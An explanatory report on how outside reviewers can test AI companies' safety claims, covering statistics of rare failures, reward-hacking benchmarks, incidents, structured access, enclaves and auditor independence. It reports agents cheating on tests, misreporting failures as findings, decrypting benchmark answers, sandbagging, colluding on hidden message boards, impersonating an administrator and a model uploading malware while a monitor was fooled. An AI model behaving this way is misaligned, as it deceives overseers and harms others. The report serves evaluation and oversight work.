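Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

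| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures this would mean in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

The model with 300 clean runs might never fail. The rule gives the highest failure rate that the test hasn't ruled out, which can be far above the likely rate. But popular models get far more than a million uses, so a test of a few hundred runs cannot show that a rare failure won't happen.

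Very small samples can be informative if the difference is large. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had Astra play chess with a prompt that said the games tested "your ability". Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own thinking, and Astra used the engine in none of 5 games. The drop from 100% is convincing evidence that the wording mattered, but with only five games, the true rate under the new wording could still be as high as 45% (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for samples this small). Hoang also questions whether the original behaviour was cheating, since a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability.

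The rule assumes that the tester notices every failure. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses another AI model to read the record of each test run and look for cheating. It treats its counts as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches 80% of failures, then after 300 runs without an alarm the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.25%, instead of 1%.

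Test conditions also have to resemble real use. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents could see each other's work on a shared task. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An outsider who tested the same agents one at a time could get a precise answer from thousands of trials and still be wrong about how they behave in a team.

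For misuse, a low average failure rate can be falsely reassuring because attackers keep trying. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, puts the chance that an attack gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards at 2.9% per attempt. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, though a company may ban them before they reach 100 attempts.

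### Does AI help novices in a biology lab?

Companies' claims about biological weapons often depend on "uplift", or how much better people do with a model than without it. Benchmarks gave reason for concern. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a model that can answer questions about lab work won't necessarily help a beginner do it.

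Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial run by the research organisation Active Site. They recruited 153 people with minimal lab experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose the most striking outcome afterwards.

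In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group. With so few successes, the trial had little power to detect a difference. By a standard calculation, the result is compatible with AI raising the completion rate by about seven percentage points, which would roughly double it.

The smaller steps gave more information because more people completed them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a positive trend, with the AI group doing better on 16 of 17 steps, though the trend was not statistically significant. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model fitted after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. It is therefore accurate to say that AI gave novices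 no significant advantage, but the data don't show that it gave them none.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much clearer result on biology tasks done at a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

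The two studies are consistent if the hard part of lab work is manual skill, such as keeping cells alive, which text teaches poorly. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the studies also used different tasks and measures. A company could cite the first study to support a claim that its model gives novices no real help, and a critic could cite the second to dispute it. The lab trial is closer to the real threat, but the models it tested were about 18 months old by December 2026. It also doesn't cover trained biologists, for whom modest help might matter more because they start much closer to success.

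### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which is when an AI agent passes the check on its work by taking a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using and didn't report it.

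| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines the first figure as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Faisal describes it as a share of scenarios, which can't be right, because even one scenario out of 25 would be 4%.

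The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but the order near the top is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an error range from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a few more scenarios could easily change the order of the leading models. Repeating the same scenarios more times would not help much. If we treat the 25 scenarios as a random sample of all situations, a model that cheated in none of them, however often Gray Swan repeated them, might still cheat every time in around 11% of other situations.

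Low rates on ordinary tasks also may not carry over to difficult ones. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder variants, where an honest solution was harder to find. A company could fairly cite Gray Swan's result to show that its agents behave well on everyday work, but it would need other evidence for a claim about agents doing difficult research with little supervision.

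Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. That matters to an outsider judging the results, though the table shows no obvious favouritism. The models' ranking also changes from one benchmark to another. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

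### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on tasks its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff grade the output by hand against the standard they apply to colleagues. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the first round with an average of 65%. That doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task, and the models may have earned their marks on the easier parts. One task produced another case of weak elicitation, this time with an AI model running the test. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned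 no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers the November round. None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, even though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

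In February, Anthropic claimed that its model could not replace an entry-level researcher. Epoch's results support such claims for the public models it tested, and a 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores is a good reason not to rely on benchmarks alone. But Epoch had already dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. The remaining tasks are partly a selection of what models still fail at, which makes "none on any task" weaker evidence than it sounds. Epoch's work also differs from a frontier company's, where computers can automatically check the results of many experiments, and models tend to do better at clearly defined tasks.

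### How outside tests go wrong

The most common problem is that outsiders test something other than what the claim is about. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together. On one programming benchmark, Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%, but Fable 5's classifiers blocked the tasks. Someone who could test only Fable 5 might learn a lot about the classifiers without finding out how well the model can program.

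Undisclosed filters do more damage to a test than visible blocks, which the tester can report and leave out. If a hidden filter weakens an answer or sends the question to a less capable model, the result looks like an ordinary failure, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability. The AI researcher Sayash Kapoor objected to undisclosed filtering on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A filtered model might do badly in one sensitive subject but well in neighbouring ones, or answer a question properly once the tester removes an alarming word. Neither is proof of a filter, because a model can also have real gaps in its knowledge. The surest check is for someone with deeper access to run the same questions with the filters off.

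Companies can also change a model, or their account of it, after the test. A careful tester records the exact version, settings and date, and saves a copy of the company's page. OpenAI's advance draft gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the live post later gave 99.99%. Fortune could ask about the change because it had kept the draft. OpenAI said that adjustments between draft and final version are normal, which may well be true.

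Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, cites a case that Anthropic published in March 2026. While taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, then found and decrypted the answers.

In that case the awareness was visible because it appeared in the model's written reasoning. Outsiders often see only a summary of that reasoning, and even the full text may omit things that affect the model's behaviour. A better check is to build two versions of a test that differ only in how realistic they seem, and compare the results. If the model behaves well in the artificial version and badly in the realistic one, the artificial version's score was too favourable. The bias can also run the other way,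 since a model that treats a scenario as fake may do things it would avoid in a real one. An outsider who learns only that a model recognised a test therefore can't tell whether to adjust the score up or down.

Models may also have seen the test questions, with answers, in their training data. The usual sign is a higher score on published questions than on new questions of the same difficulty. Agents can also find answers during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed records of past evaluations and found agents looking up solutions online or in newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix. This is the main exception to the rule that success proves ability, and a tester can often catch it by reading transcripts of the successful runs.

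Gray Swan keeps its questions private so they don't end up in training data. Other outsiders therefore can't check whether a scenario is fair, or whether what Gray Swan counts as cheating might be a reasonable reading of unclear instructions, as Hoang argues about the chess games. Publishing a few examples and replacing them with new questions would be a sensible compromise.

### Incidents as evidence

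Real incidents avoid several of these problems. They don't depend on whether a tester tried hard enough, and one well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen. They are much weaker evidence of how often it happens.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe and about 41% as negligible. The project warns that the reports are unverified. The 3.4% can't be read as the share of all misbehaviour that is severe, because people are more likely to post about losing a week's work than about noticing a small lie. A rising count could mean worse models, more users or more interest in the subject. The collection is most useful for finding types of failure to test properly.

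The public often learns of the most serious incidents late. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems five days before OpenAI confirmed that its own agents were involved. In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the agents had communicated and collaborated beforehand. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board.

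In another case, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks. They impersonated its administrator with a username containing a lookalike Cyrillic letter. Moody (2026) writes that the incident became public only around the start of September, though OpenAI had apparently known about it for many months. If so, anyone who judged the company's agents that summer from the public record was missing one of the most relevant cases. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore reassuring only if incidents are reliably reported. To find unreported ones, outsiders can ask victims, who have less reason than the company to keep quiet.

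### Legal risk to testers

Testing whether a model's safeguards hold usually means trying to break them, which companies' terms of use often forbid. A tester who tries may lose their account mid-study. In the US, they may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and a section of copyright law that bans getting round digital locks. Lawsuits against researchers are less of a worry than the tests these risks deter people from running or publishing.

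*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow reasonable disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. The promise about accounts is harder to keep, because a researcher trying to extract weapons advice looks just like a criminal doing the same thing. The paper suggests letting independent bodies such as universities vet researchers in advance, and giving anyone who is suspended a fair appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

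Testers have since gained only partial protection. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office rejected an exemption for this kind of AI research, partly because the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control over accounts and not from the law on digital locks. The office reviews exemptions every three years, and its next round should end in October 2027. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the computer fraud law, but companies can still sue, and it is unclear whether the policy covers research on topics such as bias or deception. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research, but it protects testers only when the company whose system they are testing has adopted it.

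## Structured access: what each level lets a reviewer establish

A safe harbor would protect people who test the product on sale. Reviewers would still need structured access to examine the stronger model that staff use in-house, a version with the filters off, or any record of how the company trained it.

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed releasing AI models through an interface the developer controls, usually in the cloud, so that users cannot modify a model to get round its restrictions. This was an alternative to keeping a model private or publishing its weights (its trained parameters), which anyone could then copy and alter. Most commercial AI is now released through such an interface. The idea was applied to audits only later.

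Commercial interfaces suit customers better than researchers. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager found that these interfaces didn't give outside researchers the access they needed. Researchers wanted to retrain models, compare versions, and know that the version they had tested would still exist when someone tried to repeat the work.

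Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that black-box tests, in which an auditor sends inputs and sees outputs, miss failures that deeper access would reveal and give little information about their causes. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity, and "outside-the-box" access adds code, documents, training data and the company's own test results. Casper and colleagues also pointed out that auditors can get most of the benefit of white-box access without a copy of the weights if the company runs their analyses on its own machines. A company that refuses white-box access on security grounds should therefore explain why this arrangement wouldn't work.

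### What each level can settle

A reviewer who can only query the model can refute the claim that a product never gives dangerous help, since one dangerous answer is enough, but can't establish what the model could do without its filters. Providing this access requires almost nothing from the company if the model is already on sale. Before release, the company also has to trust the reviewer to keep the model's existence secret. METR limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames.

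Switching off the safeguards lets a reviewer tell a safe model from a dangerous one behind a good filter. The Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic ships with its products. Anthropic later found that Claude Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so a test of Fable 5 would not have revealed the behaviour. With this level of access, a reviewer can confirm that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because the model may be underperforming on purpose. The security risk is much higher, since anyone who steals the reviewer's login gets the unfiltered model. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run pre-release models this way.

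Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem, can show that it recognised a test or planned a shortcut, but they cannot show that it had no such plan. In one incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic made the mistake of taking this more or less at face value, and described this and other incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment.

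Anthropic then edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted the model from points partway through. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to judge the systems real. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. One of its newer monitors, which reads models' reasoning, would also have missed the incident because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

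A reviewer who read only the trace would probably have agreed with Anthropic's July account. To test it, they would have needed permission to edit the transcript and rerun the model. They would also want to know how the company trained the model's reasoning, because OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to cheat without writing about it. Companies guard raw reasoning because competitors can train their own models on it. Even so, four companies gave METR access to internal models with raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments (agents running without the company's permission), but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

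Fine-tuning, or training a model further on new examples, is the best check on whether a model has a hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to do badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations, without the password, was often enough to restore the full ability. This worked less reliably when good demonstrations weren't available, which is a problem for skills that no human has. Fine-tuning also can't establish how often the original model misbehaves, because it changes the model. And since it can remove a model's refusals, the company has to protect the retrained copy as carefully as an unfiltered one.

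Access to a model's internals allows more direct experiments. A reviewer can find the internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour rose somewhat. Such an experiment can refute a claim that a model's good behaviour is unrelated to evaluation awareness.

The best evidence that deeper access helps comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. With four teams and one model, this is suggestive at best, and it doesn't show how much the weights helped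 and how much the data did. The teams also knew they were taking part in an auditing exercise, whereas a reviewer who finds nothing in a real model can't tell whether there was anything to find.

Researchers still cannot determine a model's aims from its weights. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reports only that its analysis of internal activity "weakly" suggested a mismatch between what the model wrote and its internal state. Access to the weights could also do the most harm of any level, because a company that loses control of its weights can never regain it.

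Reviewers who understood a model completely would still need documents, logs and interviews with staff to learn how the company uses it, such as whether classifiers ran on contractors' chats or what share of internal traffic the monitors read. Reviewers sometimes get this kind of access without the others. For its review of a 2025 pilot risk report, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Such evidence can establish whether a safeguard was running on a given date, but not whether the company has handed over everything relevant, and staff may sincerely misjudge their own work. The evidence also contains many of the commercial secrets a company most wants to keep from competitors, so reviewers may be unable to publish what convinced them.

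### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much a reviewer can see matters, but so does who selected it. A thousand pages of documents give little assurance if the company chose all of them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the reviewer takes on trust | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
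| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company supplies; the findings mainly concern one system | The best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company says, thanks to more non-public evidence about the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, but still enough that serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Too little for the company to deceive the reviewer about anything that matters | Not yet feasible |

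Only AAL-4 would let a reviewer rule out "materially significant deception", which is hard because it means proving a negative. To be sure that a company doesn't have a more dangerous model than the one it presented, a reviewer would need to account for the company's computing power without relying on the company's own figures. They would also need records that staff couldn't alter, to be sure that nobody had removed a damaging log. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally, and want companies to start piloting methods for the top two levels.

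In practice, every current review assumes that the company isn't lying on a large scale. That may be reasonable when many employees would have to keep the secret and exposure would ruin the company. The assumption gets weaker as the stakes rise, because a company has far more reason to hide something when a finding could stop a major release.

### The incident Anthropic's first scan missed

A company can also mislead a reviewer without meaning to. Anthropic's first scan for break-ins missed one because the AI agent it relied on to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. In September it disclosed this fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

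METR didn't discover the incident, but its request for the underlying transcripts led Anthropic to it. If METR had asked only for the files on the three known incidents, even a careful report might have covered only those three. The agreement was broader. According to Anthropic, METR gets eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend. It can also read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview staff, who are free to share confidential information.

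Anthropic's wider search first checked 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those. The search found nothing else as severe.

To check whether the search missed incidents, a reviewer could hide a few dozen realistic fake ones among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. Some of the fakes should include claims in the model's reasoning that everything is a simulation, since that argument has already fooled one of Anthropic's monitors. Reading a random sample of the 472 million unflagged transcripts would hardly help. Even if 3,000 of them were clean, the rule of three would still allow a rate of 0.1%, or about 470,000 missed incidents. The search did find all four known cases, but a search that missed half of all incidents would still have about a 6% chance of doing so.

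### Employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside auditors inside the leading AI companies. Anthropic started with METR. It announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying it wants to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

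EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and office space, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic also encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk. This is a big improvement on asking for documents, because reviewers who can search for themselves may find something they wouldn't have known to request. But METR may also share the risk teams' blind spots, since it won't see any group of users that those teams' tools don't cover.

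METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

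An assessment that METR published on 5 November illustrates what deep access can achieve. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which nobody could work out from the public models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

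METR's central estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, a wide range for so much work. Including other developers' models lowered the central estimate to 1.4. METR thought this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. More documents might reduce some of this uncertainty, but much of it comes from how to interpret evidence METR already had.

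Readers outside the company see less of the evidence than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe the important redactions, so readers can learn what METR thinks and roughly why, but they can't check whether the evidence supports it.

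OpenAI has published no equivalent terms for an outsider to compare with these. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, praised Amodei's proposal, but the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reported on 19 October that OpenAI had not yet announced plans to bring evaluators in. METR read thousands of logs to help investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, but access for one incident is much narrower than the access of a standing team that can choose what to investigate. The auditor that OpenAI promised to hire under the White House accord may not get much more access, since the accord doesn't specify what an auditor must be allowed to see.

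### Testing a model without seeing the weights

Some of the secrecy problem has technical solutions. One is a secure enclave, a part of a computer chip designed so that even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. A test could work like this:

1. The company encrypts the weights, and the reviewer encrypts the test questions.
2. The enclave loads a testing program that both sides have inspected.
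3. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the program, which both sides compare with the one they agreed on.
4. If it matches, each side sends its decryption key to the enclave.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases only the agreed results, and erases the rest.

The reviewer tests the model without seeing its weights. The company never sees the test questions, so it can't train a model to pass them. The two sides must limit which results they agree to share with the reviewer, because a reviewer who could extract unlimited internal data might be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

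Enclaves are least reliable against someone who can physically tamper with the machine. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD secure hardware using equipment that cost less than $1,000. If the company being reviewed owns the server, it is best placed to attempt such an attack. Putting the server in a data centre run by someone both sides trust would reduce the risk.

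### Proving which model answered

An enclave can test whatever weights the company supplies, but a reviewer also needs to know whether customers get the same model. Provable inference addresses this with cryptography:

1. The company publishes a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the weights. Nobody can work out the weights from it, and the company can't feasibly find different weights that match.
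2. The reviewer tests the model with that fingerprint.
3. A user later sends a prompt and gets an answer.
4. The company computes a proof that the committed weights, given that prompt, produced that answer.
5. The user checks the proof against the fingerprint without learning anything else about the weights.

A model's output is usually partly random, so the company also has to commit to the source of randomness. Otherwise it could generate many answers and pick the one it liked.

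The main obstacle is computing time. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single computation by a model with 13 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. Spot checks take much less computation. The company commits to a log of its answers, and a trusted machine holding the weights reruns a random selection. If the company substituted another model for a fraction f of answers, the chance that k checks catch at least one substitution is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With 1% of answers substituted, 300 checks would have about a 95% chance. But if the company substituted one answer in a million, the same checks would almost certainly miss it. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the checker has to allow small discrepancies, and a company could try to hide small changes to the model within that margin.

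Even a perfect proof establishes only that particular weights produced a particular answer. It doesn't show that those weights are safe, that the reviewer tested them well, or that the company has no stronger model in-house. It doesn't cover the filters and tools around the model unless the company commits to those too. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on contractors' chats for eleven months, yet every answer in those chats could have come with a valid proof that the right model had produced it.

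### What to ask for

The access a reviewer should ask for depends on the claim, and more access isn't always more useful. For example, having a model's weights won't help a reviewer find out whether staff read the monitors' alerts.

| Claim | Access to ask for | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The product won't help with weapons | An account that the company won't suspend for testing | Rare failures and more skilled attackers |
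| The model can't do something dangerous | The model without safeguards, with fine-tuning and good tools | Whether someone could elicit more |
| The model behaves well when it thinks nobody is watching | Raw reasoning, edited reruns and internals | Situations nobody tried |
| Safeguards cover all internal use | Logs, staff interviews and a list of exemptions | Use that the company doesn't log |
| There were only a few incidents | The full set of transcripts, the search method, and a test with planted cases | Incidents that left no transcript |
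| The tested model is the one customers get | A commitment to the weights and filters, with spot checks | Models the company uses only in-house |

Some claims are too vague for any level of access to settle. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make structured claims that a reviewer could cleanly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI model would try to escape human control. A company whose models do well on alignment benchmarks may have trained them to behave well or only to pass the benchmarks. Even a reviewer with complete access might have to rely on judgement, and Cotra worries about basing safety standards on judgements that nobody else can examine. An outsider should therefore ask the company what finding would make it withdraw the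 claim, and then ask for the access needed to look for that finding.

Regulators may be able to demand this access, and academics can sometimes negotiate for part of it. Journalists will rarely get any, but they can ask the reviewer whether the tests used the same model that staff use today, who chose the documents and transcripts the reviewer saw, and what the reviewer asked for and did not get.

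## Weighing an outside reviewer's report

Most outsiders will never see the evidence that a reviewer saw. They will read a conclusion, such as "we agree that the risk is low", and have to decide how much it should change their minds. It should change them only if the reviewer would have been less likely to reach that conclusion had the risk been high. Six questions help a reader judge this:

1. Who chose the reviewer, and who paid?
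2. What did the reviewer see?
3. What did the reviewer take on trust?
4. Could the company veto or redact the review?
5. Did withheld material affect the conclusion?
6. Has the reviewer ever disagreed with the company?

The order matters because generous access is of little use if the company picked a reviewer for being agreeable, and the company risks nothing by promising not to redact if the reviewer saw nothing sensitive.

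AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, addresses many of the same issues. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. Questions 1 and 4 are mainly about independence, question 2 is about access, and questions 3 and 5 are about transparency. Answering question 6 takes several reviews, so a standard for single evaluations can't settle it. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, so a METR review that meets the standard follows rules METR helped write. That is hard to avoid in a field with so few experienced evaluators, but readers shouldn't count METR's compliance as a separate endorsement.

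### Who chose and paid

The best experiment on this question is about factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants in heavily polluting industries had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants and put a random half of them under new rules for two years:

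- Each plant got a randomly assigned auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Even if every reported violation was real, 52 of every 93 plants that passed were over the limit. Learning that a plant had passed should therefore have lowered a reader's estimate that it was over the limit only from 59% to 56%.

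Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. The same audit firms reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules than at other plants, so the improvement didn't come from giving the work to more honest firms. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the dirtiest plants accounting for most of the reduction.

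The lesson that applies best to AI is that auditors can shade their reports to please a client who is free to replace them. Some of the remedies are harder to copy. Another engineer can check an emissions reading soon afterwards, but nobody can directly check a judgement that catastrophe is unlikely. A second team could still repeat much of the work behind that judgement, such as rerunning some of the evaluations on the same model or rereading a random sample of transcripts. Assigning reviewers at random is difficult when there are few frontier companies and qualified reviewers, and a reviewer may need months to learn how a company works. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, which probably explains why they cleaned up once auditors reported honestly. If an AI company's reviewer can only publish findings, the reviewer might report honestly without the company changing its behaviour.

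The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that central payment would have worked by itself. That matters for Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, announced in September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

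Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better, but says neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A month later, Anthropic listed its criteria for an evaluator, which included owning no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

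Accenture as a whole probably meets the financial test. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion in revenue. The money would matter much more to Faculty. Accenture's own use of Claude, and its business of helping clients adopt AI, may be a bigger conflict of interest. If its evaluators found Claude unsafe, Accenture would have to explain why it had given the model to its own staff.

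Pooled funding would help, but if Anthropic still picked its evaluator, the evaluator would have a reason to keep Anthropic happy. In Gujarat, the plants lost control of both the payment and the choice of auditor. Anthropic could take the choice away from its managers by giving it to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report, but according to thezvi it had not.

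### What METR saw and what it took on trust

METR doesn't accept money from AI companies, so Anthropic doesn't pay for its reviews, but Anthropic still decides whether to give it access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail. Anthropic had claimed a very low risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models took on their own. METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests.

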